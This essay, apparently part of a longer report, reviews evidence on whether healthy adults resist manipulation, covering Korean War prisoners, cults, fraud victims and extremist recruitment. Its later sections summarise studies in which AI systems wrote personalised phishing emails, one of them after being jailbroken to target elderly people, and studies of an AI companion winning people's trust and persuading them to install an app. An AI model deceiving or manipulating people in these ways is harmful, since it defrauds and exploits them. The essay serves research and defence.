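The Korean War figures are better because they cover nearly all the survivors. China and North Korea captured about 7,100 Americans, of whom some 2,700 died in captivity and about 4,400 went home. Only 21 refused repatriation, about one survivor in 200, and most of them left China within about a dozen years. Some of the 21 had informed on fellow prisoners and had good reason to fear going home, so the number of converts may have been even lower.

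Far more prisoners cooperated with their captors than converted. American army researchers classed about 15% of the returned soldiers as collaborators, for acts such as signing peace petitions or making broadcasts. The psychologist Edgar Schein, who interviewed prisoners on their release, explained that the captors obtained this cooperation by separating officers from their men, encouraging informing so that prisoners stopped trusting each other, and holding back cheerful letters from home. They also began with trivial requests and worked up to serious ones. A man who had agreed that the United States was not perfect might next list its faults, and later read the list aloud to others.

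The prisoners were also hungry, ill and under threat, so much of what Schein described was coercion rather than persuasion. Still, 99.5% of survivors refused to change sides, which is impressive evidence of resistance, although their circumstances may also have helped. They lived among fellow Americans, knew that their captors were enemies and expected to go home, none of which is true of a guest at a religious workshop.

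### How groups keep their members

High-control groups can't normally lock people up, but several of the methods Schein described work without imprisonment. The groups start, though, by treating newcomers kindly. At Unification Church workshops, according to The Spectator, members never left a guest alone and showered her with compliments. Someone in Liverpool told Barker that she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as the "beautiful person of the weekend". This attention takes the group little effort, and it gives a lonely guest an immediate reason to come back, whether or not the doctrine is true.

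The commitments then grow. A guest agrees to a dinner, then a weekend, then a longer course, and no one ever asks her to decide whether to give up her career. Tinelli and colleagues describe a "procrastination of disobedience", in which refusing the next request always seems harder than giving in a little further. The New York Review of Books recounts how Chris Edwards, a college graduate who liked Kant and Hegel, went from his first dinner with the group to full-time membership in barely six weeks. By the fourth week he was teaching newcomers himself, and people who argue for a belief in public often come to hold it more firmly.

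Isolation cuts people off from those who might object. When Edwards telephoned home from the group's camp at Boonville in California, a member stood close enough to hear both sides of the call. His experience may not have been typical, since he is a single witness and the Californian branch had a reputation for recruiting harder than others. Long working hours can also isolate members. In *Living Divine Principle*, Barker describes a member working sixteen hours a day without holidays, which leaves little time for old friends. Someone who comes to rely on a chatbot for most of her advice can also lose outside opinions, even without joining a group.

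Cults limit what members tell each other as well as what they learn from outside. Barker found that Unification Church members could have conversations with her that they could hardly have with anyone else, because they regarded most outsiders as satanic and a fellow member might feel obliged to report their doubts to the leaders. In such a group, twenty people may have the same doubt and each believe they are the only one. Members who speak up tend to leave early, as Tinelli and colleagues note, so those who remain hear even less disagreement.

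Finally, leaving becomes harder. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, notes that a member may have married, had children and made a home inside the group, and may have broken with her old friends. Of the 20 former members Buxant and Saroglou studied, 14 lost family or friends when they left, and four of them left a partner behind. A member may therefore stay for years after she stops believing, and outsiders can't easily tell her from a believer.

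In *"Moonies" get married*, Galanter followed up 305 engaged members of the Unification Church. Three years later, 95% were still active in the Church and 85% had married the partner their religious leader had chosen. Most of Barker's recruits, by contrast, left within two years. But Galanter's subjects were long-standing members, and those who disliked the life had presumably left before the study began, so one would expect few departures even from a group that did nothing to prevent them. The difference therefore doesn't establish that marriage and years of sacrifice tie people to a group, though they may.

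People who leave a cult may still believe in it. *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts* reports Galanter's study of 66 former members. Twenty-three had suffered serious emotional problems after leaving, but after an average of 3.8 years the group had settled into stable lives. Most still felt some loyalty to the Church and its beliefs. On this evidence, healthy adults do recover, in that they leave and resume ordinary lives, but it can take years and they may never conclude that anyone misled them.

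### Educated members of Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known evidence against another supposed vulnerability, low ability. On 20 March 1995, five of its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. One, Ikuo Hayashi, was an experienced heart surgeon. Three of the others had studied physics or applied physics, one of them at the University of Tokyo. Masami Tsuchiya, the chemist who led the sarin production, had a master's degree.

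These men had joined the group through yoga and meditation classes. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, asked them for violence only after years of smaller demands. By then they lived in communes, had given their property to the group, and knew what it did to people who tried to leave. Violent extremist groups often draw people in through similarly small steps.

Aum's recruitment of scientists shows that scientific training does not make a person immune to recruitment. Education may even have helped the group, since clever members can think of better reasons for what they have already decided to believe. But the case cannot show that educated people are as easy to recruit as others. Most of Aum's roughly 10,000 followers in Japan were not scientists, and the group gave its scientists unusual prominence because it wanted weapons.

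### The brainwashing dispute

In November 1978, more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana, most of them from drinking cyanide. Not all of them died willingly. Barker notes that several died of gunshot wounds while trying to escape, and that nearly 300 of the dead were under 17. People asked how reasonably well-educated adults could kill themselves on Jones's orders, and many concluded that he must have controlled their minds. Some parents hired "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children from other groups and hold them until they renounced their faith.

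The clinical psychologist Margaret Singer was the most prominent defender of the brainwashing theory. She examined returned prisoners from Korea in the 1950s and later interviewed hundreds of current and former cult members. She argued that cults had learned to produce the effects of thought reform without imprisoning people, by combining deception, group pressure, exhaustion and dependence. She thought most recruits were ordinary people whom a group had approached at a difficult time, and she did not consider recruits mentally ill. Her theory therefore contradicts the resistance assumption more directly than her opponents' theory does.

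Most sociologists disagreed with the brainwashing theory. *A critique of brainwashing claims*, by Richardson, describes it as an appealing explanation for why young adults join, since it implies that they did not choose to. He argued that converts are actively looking for something, and that they try a group and often move on. Barker took her 90% refusal rate as evidence that the Church's techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible. She also pointed out that the theory's supporters relied heavily on former members who had been deprogrammed, and that these members condemned their old groups much more than people who had left on their own.

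Both camps had interests at stake. Scholars testified as expert witnesses on each side in court cases, and some sociologists, including Barker, defended attending conferences that the Unification Church sponsored. A British public research council funded her own research.

The American Psychological Association (APA) asked Singer to lead a task force on the subject. *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion* (Singer, 1986) covered cults, commercial self-improvement courses and some kinds of psychotherapy. According to *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986* (Thomas, 1986), members of the responsible board mostly thought it a good report at first. But in May 1987, after two outside experts and two of its own members reviewed the report, the board rejected it for lacking "scientific rigor" and an even-handed approach (American Psychological Association, 1987).

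One outside reviewer, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, wrote that brainwashing was not a recognised theoretical concept and did not explain anything, but he also wrote that psychologists did not know much about techniques of persuasion and control. The other, Jeffrey Fisher, objected that no data supported the report's statement that a significant percentage of cult members were clearly harmed, but he also wrote that the field had no good, hard data. The board said that it lacked the information to take a position.

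Amitrani and Di Marzio (2000) searched for the documents and concluded, in *"Mind Control" in New Religious Movements and the American Psychological Association*, that the APA had not declared brainwashing unscientific, although people have since cited the decision as proof that it had. The 1987 memorandum supports their conclusion, since it rejects a report and leaves the question open. The APA (1989) later said more harshly that the reviewers had found the report to lack scientific merit, but that is still a judgment on one document.

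The APA had also signed a brief in a lawsuit against the Unification Church by two former members, David Molko and Tracy Leal. CESNUR's *Documents on Brainwashing Controversies and the APA* dates the brief to 10 February 1987 and the APA's motion to withdraw from it to 27 March. Recruiters in San Francisco had concealed their Church membership from both plaintiffs. In 1988 the Supreme Court of California allowed the plaintiffs to sue for fraud over this. Their case shows that a group can manipulate people without any special power over their minds. Someone who doesn't know who is talking to them cannot check the speaker's record, and so loses one of the main defences against bad information.

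Some deprogrammers told frightened parents that cults' techniques were irresistible, and Barker's figures refute that. The figures are still consistent with a technique that works on a few people, just as a disease can be infectious even if nine out of ten people exposed to it don't catch it.

In the late 1990s the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki revived brainwashing theory in a form consistent with the high refusal rate. He argued that brainwashing is a way of keeping members and has little to do with recruiting them. In his account, a group concentrates on a small core of members, reshaping them until leaving becomes emotionally almost unbearable. High turnover among newcomers therefore doesn't count against the theory, because the group never tried to brainwash most of them.

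Critics replied that the theory had become hard to test, since a devoted member who finds the life fulfilling looks much like one who can't bear to leave. A fair test would follow recruits from their first day, measure their beliefs, their outside ties and what they would lose by leaving, and then see which of these predicted who stayed. Barker and Galanter followed people through the first stage. The later years, when control is tightest, are much less well documented, partly because the groups decide whom researchers may meet.

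## Victims of fraud

Fraud is manipulation by any definition, because the fraudster lies about who he is or what he is selling. Researchers can also measure how much money victims lose. If healthy adults resist manipulation, people who lose money to fraud should be confused, lonely, old or poorly educated more often than targets who don't.

### How many people fall victim

Estimates of how common fraud is vary between population surveys, mainly because the surveys use different definitions. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) estimated from a survey that 15.9% of adults, or about 40 million people, were victims in 2017. The Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated 1.25%, or about 3 million, from its own survey that year. The FTC's survey covered a much broader range of frauds, including weight-loss products that did not work as promised.

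If the lower estimate is right, all the victims could come from a small vulnerable minority. The FTC's estimate would require that minority to include about one adult in six, and more if different people fall victim in different years.

Burnes and colleagues (2017) pooled surveys of older Americans who lived at home and had no cognitive impairment, and estimated that about one in 18 falls victim to fraud each year. Healthy adults are therefore not immune, though they may still be safer than vulnerable people.

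### Losses by age

Most fraud figures in the news come from complaints rather than surveys. Americans reported losing $15.9 billion in 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026), and the FTC received about 3 million reports, up from 2.6 million the year before. AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, puts the 2024 losses at $12.5 billion.

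Older people who report fraud are less likely than younger ones to have lost money, but those who did lose money lost more. In a December 2025 report to Congress, the FTC put the median loss among people aged 80 and over at more than $1,600. The 2024 median across all ages was $497. The contrast is sharpest in the 2025 Illinois complaints that Shimpi charted in *Younger Illinoisans get scammed more often*. Among complainants aged 19 and under, 41.5% had lost money, with a median loss of $129. Among those aged 80 and over, 16.0% had, with a median loss of $1,500. AARP notes that older people tend to have more to lose. A teenager with $129 in the bank can't lose $1,500, however gullible he is, so the size of a loss is weak evidence of how well someone resists manipulation.

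Averages overstate the typical loss even further. The FBI recorded $7.7 billion in internet crime losses among people aged 60 and over in 2025, an average of more than $38,500 per complaint, according to AgriNews' *Senior News Line* (2026). A few very large losses can produce an average like that. An FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* attributed part of the rise in total losses to a sharp increase in the number of people losing $100,000 or more.

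The percentages are also a poor guide to who is easy to fool, because they describe people who complained, not everyone fraudsters approached. As a hypothetical example, suppose fraudsters approach 1,000 young people and 1,000 old people, and 100 in each group lose money. Half the victims in each group complain, as do 8% of the young people and 29% of the old people who lost nothing. Then 41% of the young complainants and 16% of the old ones lost money. That gap is nearly the same as the one in Illinois, even though the two groups were equally easy to fool. The FTC says that older people may be better at avoiding losses, more inclined to report attempts that failed, or both.

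Random surveys avoid this problem. Ross, Grossmann and Schryer (2014) reviewed them and found no compelling evidence that fraud disproportionately affects older people. But victims may not admit in a survey that they were defrauded. In 2011, AARP surveyed people it already knew to be victims, and a little over a third of those aged 55 or over acknowledged it, compared with more than half of the younger ones. Surveys may therefore miss a larger share of older victims.

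Nobody knows how much fraud goes unreported. Older adults reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024, but the FTC estimates that they actually lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, according to FOX 13's *FTC finds spike in reported losses from fraud among seniors*. Complaints covered about 3% to 24% of the money, so the people who complain could easily differ from the typical victim.

### Investors and lottery players

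Researchers have studied victims of investment fraud most closely, partly because the losses are so large. According to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*, investment scams accounted for about half of all the money Americans reported losing to fraud in 2025.

A 2006 study for what is now the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, the educational arm of the American brokerage industry's regulator, found that known victims of investment fraud scored higher than non-victims on questions about finance. AARP's 2011 study found that investment fraud victims also tended to be men with above-average education and income. Victims of lottery fraud, who pay a fee to collect a prize that does not exist, tended to have less education and less money than average.

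Only people with savings can lose them to a fake investment, and these people tend to be better educated and to know more about finance. Financial knowledge among victims therefore doesn't show that knowledge makes people easier to cheat, and victims should be compared with other investors. DeLiema, Shadel and Pak (2020) compared about 200 known victims with about 800 ordinary investors. The victims cared more about becoming wealthy, traded more often, and were more likely to have bought investments after an unsolicited call or an advertisement. Some of these differences may reflect greater exposure to fraud instead of weakness, since someone who listens to more sales pitches will meet more fraudsters.

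Other frauds affect different groups of people. According to the FTC's report to Congress, older Americans are much more likely than younger ones to report losing money to fake technical support, prize draws, romance fraud and people posing as government officials. A retired engineer might dismiss an email about a lottery win but still give a caller control of his computer. This variation makes a single trait of gullibility less plausible, although it doesn't rule out traits that slightly raise a person's risk of falling for every kind of fraud.

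### Cognitive decline and loneliness

Boyle and colleagues (2019) tested the scam awareness of 935 older people without dementia and followed them for about six years on average. Those with low awareness were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. Poor judgment about fraud can therefore be an early sign of decline, and it may appear while a person still counts as healthy. However, the study did not measure whether anyone lost money.

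In a study of about 4,400 older Americans by Lichtenberg, Stickney and Paulson (2013), 4.5% said that someone had defrauded them in the past five years. The figure was 14% among people who were highly depressed and had few of their social needs met, compared with 4.1% among everyone else.

This is good evidence that vulnerability matters, since it more than tripled the risk. But the three percentages imply that the vulnerable group made up only about 4% of the sample and about an eighth of the victims. Some of the other victims may have been vulnerable in other ways, but a programme that protected only depressed and isolated people would have missed most of the victims.

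Having someone to talk to may protect people from fraud, because the other person can spot the lie. In a 2019 study for the FINRA foundation and the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that collects reports of scams, DeLiema and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people who had reported a scam. Nearly half had ignored the fraudster, 30% had responded without losing anything, and 23% had lost money. Those who lost money were more likely to be lonely or to have had nobody to discuss the offer with. They also scored lower on financial literacy, whereas victims of investment fraud had scored higher in the 2006 study.

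### A scale of susceptibility to persuasion

If fraud victims are a distinct kind of person, a good questionnaire should be able to identify them. *We will make you like our research* (Modic, Anderson and Palomäki, 2018) presents one built for this purpose, the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale. Its 54 items measure ten traits, including self-control, sensation seeking, a tendency to think ahead, openness to social influence, attitudes to advertising and the desire to be unique.

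The test used 6,609 volunteers who had found the survey on the BBC Future website. The survey described ten frauds, such as fake lottery wins, suspiciously cheap flats and emails asking for bank passwords, and asked about volunteers' experience of them over the previous three years. Of the volunteers, 42% had responded to at least one and 22% had lost something. People interested in fraud probably chose to take part, so these aren't rates for the general population. But 76% of the volunteers had a university degree, so unless nearly all the non-graduates lost something, many graduates did.

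The scale only weakly predicted who fell for the frauds. Modic and colleagues used a statistic that runs from 0 (no predictive value) to 1 (perfect prediction). It was 0.10 for finding an offer plausible and 0.07 for responding to one. The desire to be unique was the trait most clearly linked to responding. Each extra point on it raised the odds of responding by 17%, which would take someone with an average chance of responding from 42% to about 46%.

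For losing something, the figure was higher, at 0.31. However, that model also included whether the person had responded to a fraudster, which multiplied the odds of a loss almost twelvefold. Few people lose money to a fraudster they ignored, so we can learn little about personality from the higher figure. Once the model took responding into account, only the desire to be unique still had a statistically significant link with losses by the usual standard.

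A bank that used the scale to choose which customers to protect would leave out many future victims. The scale may omit the traits that matter, or circumstances may matter more, such as whether a fake delivery notice arrives when someone is expecting a parcel. Modic and colleagues cite earlier research that describes falling for a scam as a momentary lapse of judgment with no direct link to intelligence.

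### Phishing emails written by AI

Phishing emails are disguised as messages from a trustworthy sender so that the recipient will click a link or hand over a password. They suit experiments well because researchers can randomly assign which email each person receives and count the clicks.

Early AI-written phishing emails worked less well than those designed by experts. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an experiment with 112 people, emails written by the language model GPT-4 had click rates of 30–44%, compared with 69–79% for expert-designed emails and 19–28% for generic ones.

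A year later the gap had closed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, and randomly divided them into four groups. The participants expected to receive targeted marketing.

| Email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email (control) | 12% |
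| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written and sent by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 73%. The experts were also at a disadvantage because they wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI system tailored each message to its recipient. The experts' click rate was lower than in 2023, so the AI's apparent catch-up may be partly due to a less effective expert email. Still, about half of a well-educated group clicked, which is evidence against the idea that only a few vulnerable people would.

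Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, then tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers from two organisations in California. Twelve (11%) clicked on a link. This doesn't show that older people resist better than students, because the emails were different and the volunteers knew they were in a study about email. The study also had no younger group and no group that received ordinary phishing, so it can't show that older people are especially vulnerable. One of the twelve was an 85-year-old retired physician whose bank had recently stopped a payment he was making in a real scam.

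The best evidence comes from a much larger trial at a university. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) emailed 7,741 people as part of the university's security training. The recipients had been warned in a briefing a week before the first emails.

| Email | Delivered | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 4.1% |
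| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by people | 99 | 24.2% |

AI made no difference to the click rate for generic phishing emails. Personalising the emails with AI more than doubled the click rate, but personalising them by hand produced more than twice the AI rate. On this task, the AI system was not a superhuman or even an expert persuader. Czybik and colleagues used small models that ran on their own computers. Their institute, BIFOLD, argues in *AI Goes Phishing* that stronger models and untrained recipients would produce more clicks. That seems likely, though the trial did not test it.

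Personal details don't always make a phishing email more convincing. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers AI-written phishing emails with four levels of detail about their jobs, and told them the emails were fake. Each added level raised the average rating of how convincing an email was by only 2.4 points out of 100, and details that were wrong or out of place made people suspicious. This looks like the vigilance that Sperber and Mercier describe, though an attacker with accurate information could exploit this vigilance. Of these workers, 93% were somewhat or very confident that they could detect phishing.

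A click also does not always lead to a loss. Many people who click would stop at the next step, and neither experiment by Heiding's group nor the university trial followed anyone past the click. The click rates are therefore upper limits on the share of recipients these emails could have defrauded.

### AI partners in romance scams

Romance fraud takes weeks of friendly conversation, so it tests a different skill. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them trafficking victims forced to do the work. They then ran an experiment in which 22 people, mostly graduates from around a university, had platonic text conversations with two partners for seven days. The participants thought both partners were human, but one was an AI system.

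Participants reported significantly more trust in the AI partner and sent it at least 70% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI partner persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) and the human partner 18% (about four). One participant called the AI partner's companionship "almost addictive". A few suspected during the week that it was an AI but accepted its denials. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly guessed which one, so the conversations had probably contained clues.

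The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not real scammers. They did this as part of their jobs and may have been less attentive than an AI system with no other tasks. The human and AI partners recommended different apps, and installing an app is much easier than sending money. Ten of the 32 people who began the main study dropped out, and the study had no group in which a stranger made the same request without a week of conversation. The study shows that an AI system can win the trust of educated adults and use it to obtain a small favour, but not that it outperforms an experienced scammer or could persuade people to hand over their savings.

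### Better persuasion and cheaper contact

AI can increase fraud by persuading a larger share of the people it contacts or by contacting more people for the same money. An AI that persuades only a small share of people can still do a great deal of harm if it can contact many of them cheaply.

In the university trial, people needed nearly 12 hours to write 100 personalised emails, which produced 24 clicks. Czybik and colleagues sent 3,310 AI-written emails, which cost about $0.03 each to write and produced 330 clicks. The AI emails were less than half as persuasive, but they reached 33 times as many people and got about 14 times as many clicks. AI's whole advantage over the handmade personal emails came from reaching more people cheaply. Its advantage over generic emails, which cost almost nothing anyway, came from better persuasion, because AI made it affordable to tailor every message.

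When contacting people takes little money or effort, attackers can also try the same person repeatedly. If each email had an independent 10% chance of fooling someone, ten emails would have a 65% chance of fooling that person at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since some people never click and others learn from their first mistake, so the true figure would be lower. But someone who resists nine times out of ten can still be fooled by an attacker who keeps trying.

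Cost has so far kept romance fraud from being fully automated. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI models. All 34 insiders they asked about AI said they used ChatGPT every day, mostly to polish and translate messages and draft replies. Translation lets a gang reach people whose language none of its workers speak. The most skilled humans still handle the final request for money.

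National loss figures cannot separate the two effects. The FTC received about the same number of reports in 2024 as in the previous year, but the share of complainants who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. That might mean that fraudsters had become more persuasive, or that people had stopped bothering to report failed attempts. In 2025 reports rose by about 15% and losses by about 27%. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates in *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) that online crime cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025 and AI-enabled fraud a further $6.3 billion. The AI figure is probably too low, because victims often can't tell whether a machine wrote the message that fooled them.

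Building trust takes weeks of work, so romance scammers screen people early. Insiders described looking for money, loneliness and a lack of scepticism, and dropping anyone who had doubts or was slow to reply. Lonely people are therefore overrepresented among victims partly because of this screening. A gang that could run thousands of conversations for a few cents each would have less reason to drop anyone, and many more people who are neither lonely nor credulous would face weeks of patient attention from a fraudster.

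## People drawn into violent extremism

Violent extremist groups demand more of people than fraudsters or most cults do, since recruits may have to kill strangers and die doing it. If healthy adults resist manipulation, people who join these groups should show signs of mental illness or some other weakness far more often than everyone else. Researchers have been looking for those signs for about fifty years.

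### The search for a terrorist personality

Between 1970 and 1990, several commentators proposed that a mental disorder, often a personality disorder, made terrorists violent. *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour* (Sarma, Carthy and Cox, 2022) recounts how repeated studies failed to support this. Members of the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and of the Basque separatist group ETA seemed no more disordered than the general population, and researchers abandoned the idea.

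Part of the trouble may have been that people were looking for one personality among terrorists with many kinds of beliefs and roles. One study of 176 terrorist organisations found 33 ideologies, and an organisation needs fundraisers and drivers as well as bombers.

Sarma and colleagues pooled evidence from 73 samples of terrorists, 13,648 people in all. In the 18 samples with data on diagnoses, 17.4% had been diagnosed with a mental disorder at some time in their lives (95% confidence interval 11.1% to 26.3%). Sarma and colleagues estimate the rate in the general population at about 29%.

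Terrorists' lower rate of mental illness may not be real, because many of the studies relied on press and court reports, which can leave out an illness that had no bearing on the case. When Sarma and colleagues counted any mental health difficulty that appeared before the person joined or the authorities noticed them, the rate was 27.8%. They also rated every study as having a high risk of bias. The data make it unlikely that most terrorists are mentally ill, but they don't show that terrorists are healthier than other people.

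*Systematic Review of Mental Health Problems and Violent Extremism* (Gill, Clemmow and colleagues, 2020) found 25 studies covering 28 samples. The rate of mental health problems ranged from zero to 57%, so a writer could cite a study to support almost any opinion.

The rates vary partly because studies define mental health problems differently. In one sample of European lone attackers, 37% showed some indication of mental illness, but only 25% had a clinical diagnosis. Rates also vary with the source of information. Researchers with access to police or court data found diagnoses in 17.0% of cases, compared with 9.8% for those who used only open sources such as newspapers. Gill and colleagues pooled the samples that counted only confirmed diagnoses, a total of 1,705 people, and found a rate of 14.4%.

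### Lone attackers and group members

The samples also contain different kinds of terrorist. Corner, Gill and Mason (2016), in *Mental Health Disorders and the Terrorist*, investigated whether groups select recruits by mental health. Their data included 153 people who had acted alone or in pairs. Over 40% of these people had a diagnosed disorder, according to an article by two of the researchers for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

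The difference is clearest for severe illness. *Radicalisation in adolescents*, a review for psychiatrists, cites a schizophrenia rate of 8% among lone attackers, compared with about 1% in the general population. Delusional disorder (2%) and autism (2.5%) were also more common among lone attackers than among group members or the general population.

The most likely explanation is that groups turn unstable people away. A conspiracy depends on its members to keep secrets and follow instructions, and someone who behaves erratically could expose everyone else. People acting alone do not have to satisfy a recruiter. However, people with severe disorders may also find it harder to make the friendships through which groups recruit, and journalists may search more thoroughly for illness in a lone attacker's past.

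If groups screen out recruits with mental disorders, the low rates of disorder among their members are hard to interpret. Suppose 200 of 1,000 would-be recruits have a disorder, and the group turns away 150 of those 200 but nobody else. Only 50 of the 850 people it accepts, or about 6%, would have a disorder. The rate would be that low even if having a disorder made people more likely to volunteer. So the low rate shows that groups can find most of their members among people with no diagnosis, but not that mentally ill people are as hard to persuade as others.

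Nobody screens the people who watch publicly available propaganda. Corner and Gill, in *Is There a Nexus Between Terrorist Involvement and Mental Health*, looked at 76 people involved in attacks in the West that Islamic State may have influenced. According to media reports, 27.6% had a history of apparent psychological instability, which is close to the rate in the general population. Most of those with such a history had been inspired by Islamic State rather than directed by it.

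### Risk factors for radicalisation

Traits other than mental illness might also identify a vulnerable minority. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) combined 127 studies from 20 countries to see which of about 100 factors are associated with support for political violence, willingness to take part in it, and violence itself. It reports each association as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

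| Factor | Correlation with support for violence | Correlation with willingness to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Identity fusion (feeling at one with a group) | not reported | 0.52 |
| Obsessive passion for a cause or activity | not reported | 0.50 |
| Dehumanising other people | 0.43 | not reported |
| Belief in one's own group's superiority | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Thrill-seeking | 0.31 | not reported |
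| Criminal history | 0.29 | not reported |
| Low self-control | 0.25 | not reported |
| Lack of social contacts | 0.16 | not reported |
| Anger | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Less education | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Depression | 0.00 | not reported |

Some of the largest figures are also the least certain. The dehumanisation figure comes from 394 people, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.72. The identity fusion figure comes from 650 people, while the depression figure comes from more than 9,000.

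Several of the strongest factors also overlap with the outcome. Someone willing to fight for a group will naturally feel strongly attached to it, and may have come to feel that way only after joining. Most of the studies questioned people only once, so they cannot show which came first.

Even so, people drawn towards violence do differ from everyone else, though not mainly in the ways the resistance assumption suggests. Depression, poor education and unemployment have little or no link to support for violence, and isolation has a weak one. Thrill-seeking, low self-control and a criminal record are more strongly linked to it, but many people with these traits are psychologically healthy, and laws on manipulation are seldom meant to protect them.

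### How ordinary people become involved

The social psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues explain radicalisation by needs, narratives and networks together. The need is for significance, the sense that one matters and has other people's respect. Humiliation, failure or a chance to become a hero can trigger it. The narrative presents violence for a cause as the way to satisfy the need. The network consists of friends or comrades who accept the narrative and honour those who act on it.

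Almost everyone wants to matter, so on this account a healthy person could become a recruit after a bad year and a few new friendships. Wolfowicz and colleagues found that the quest for significance correlated only 0.14 with support for violence and 0.11 with willingness to take part. This is weak support for Kruglanski's account, but it doesn't refute it, because he expects the need to lead to violence only when the narrative and network are also present. People can also meet the need peacefully, for example by training as a nurse. A fair test would compare people who have all three factors with people who have only one or two.

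The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko separate radical opinion from radical action and picture each as a pyramid. The opinion pyramid rises from people who do not care about the cause, through sympathisers and people who justify violence, to the few who feel a personal duty to take part. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law, to terrorists. A person can be near the top of one pyramid and at the bottom of the other. Fewer than 1% of people with radical opinions ever commit radical violence, according to Wolfowicz and colleagues.

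McCauley and Moskalenko argue that action can also come before opinion. Some people join a violent group to follow a friend or lover, or for excitement and status, and adopt its beliefs later. Once inside, they may experience the same isolation and growing commitment as cult members.

If this account is right, a persuader could win thousands of people over to an extreme opinion without causing an attack, and a recruiter could bring someone into a violent group without first changing their politics. Experiments that measure only opinions would miss this kind of recruitment and could exaggerate the danger of persuading people to hold extreme opinions.

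### Why risk factors identify so few attackers

Most people with even a very good risk factor for political violence will never be violent. Suppose 100 people in a population of one million will commit political violence, and 60% of them have a certain trait, compared with 5% of everyone else. People with the trait would be about 28 times as likely as others to become violent, but only 60 of the roughly 50,000 people with it would do so.

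Of the 50,055 people with the trait, only 60, or about one in 834, would ever attack anyone. Police who watched all 50,055 would still miss the 40 attackers without the trait.

The trait is more useful among people who already hold radical opinions. If there are 10,000 such people and 1% of them act, screening for the trait would flag 60 future attackers and 495 people who will never be violent, so almost nine in ten of those flagged would still be harmless. Wolfowicz and colleagues warn that such errors can stigmatise whole communities and weaken the legitimacy of efforts to prevent radicalisation.

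### The small number of recruits

Someone who believes that healthy adults resist manipulation could cite these numbers as proof. In the mid-2010s, Islamic State distributed huge amounts of propaganda in many languages, and hardly any of the people who saw it attacked anyone. This is good evidence that propaganda cannot turn just anyone who sees it into a killer.

But a person who refuses to kill may still have accepted the message. He may think violence is justified and hold back out of fear, for the sake of his family or because he has no weapon. Sarma and colleagues note that a significant minority of people consider terrorist violence legitimate, and that few of them take part in it. Counting attackers therefore understates how many people the message convinced, although some of those who approve of violence may have reached that view without any propaganda.

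The low numbers do not show who is vulnerable either, since every recruit could come from a small minority of people. Comparisons between recruits and other people provide some evidence that mental illness is a risk factor among lone attackers, but little evidence that it is one among group members.

Experiments would be the best way to measure the effects of propaganda, but few exist. In a review of the media's influence on radicalisation, Wolfowicz and co-authors (2022) found 4 experimental studies and 49 observational ones. The earlier review found a correlation of 0.26 between exposure to radical media and support for violence, but this may be because people who already support violence seek out such material.

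### AI in extremist recruitment

The evidence that AI draws people into violent extremism is very thin. It consists mostly of officials' warnings, lists of plots and one well-documented court case, and none of it includes a control group.

In September 2026, the secretariat of the UN Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee (CTED) published a report on terrorist propaganda. According to Global Issues' *Terrorist propaganda is outpacing global efforts to stop it, UN report finds* (2026), CTED now regards propaganda as part of how terrorist groups recruit, raise money and govern territory. It lists AI and the use of gaming platforms among the emerging trends, and warns of an "acceleration gap" between the groups' tactics and governments' responses.

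CTED's head, Natalia Gherman, told the Security Council that extremists use social media and games to identify vulnerabilities and recruit people, especially the young. According to Xinhua's *Terrorism becomes more fragmented and diffuse* (2026), she said advances in AI were adding speed, scale and precision. As with fraud, greater scale could draw in more people even if the persuasion were no better. Many of the warnings concern children, whose recruitment shows little about how well healthy adults resist.

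In *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, identifies at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. But the study is about how AI helps people plan attacks, so the count does not show that a chatbot persuaded any of the plotters to commit violence.

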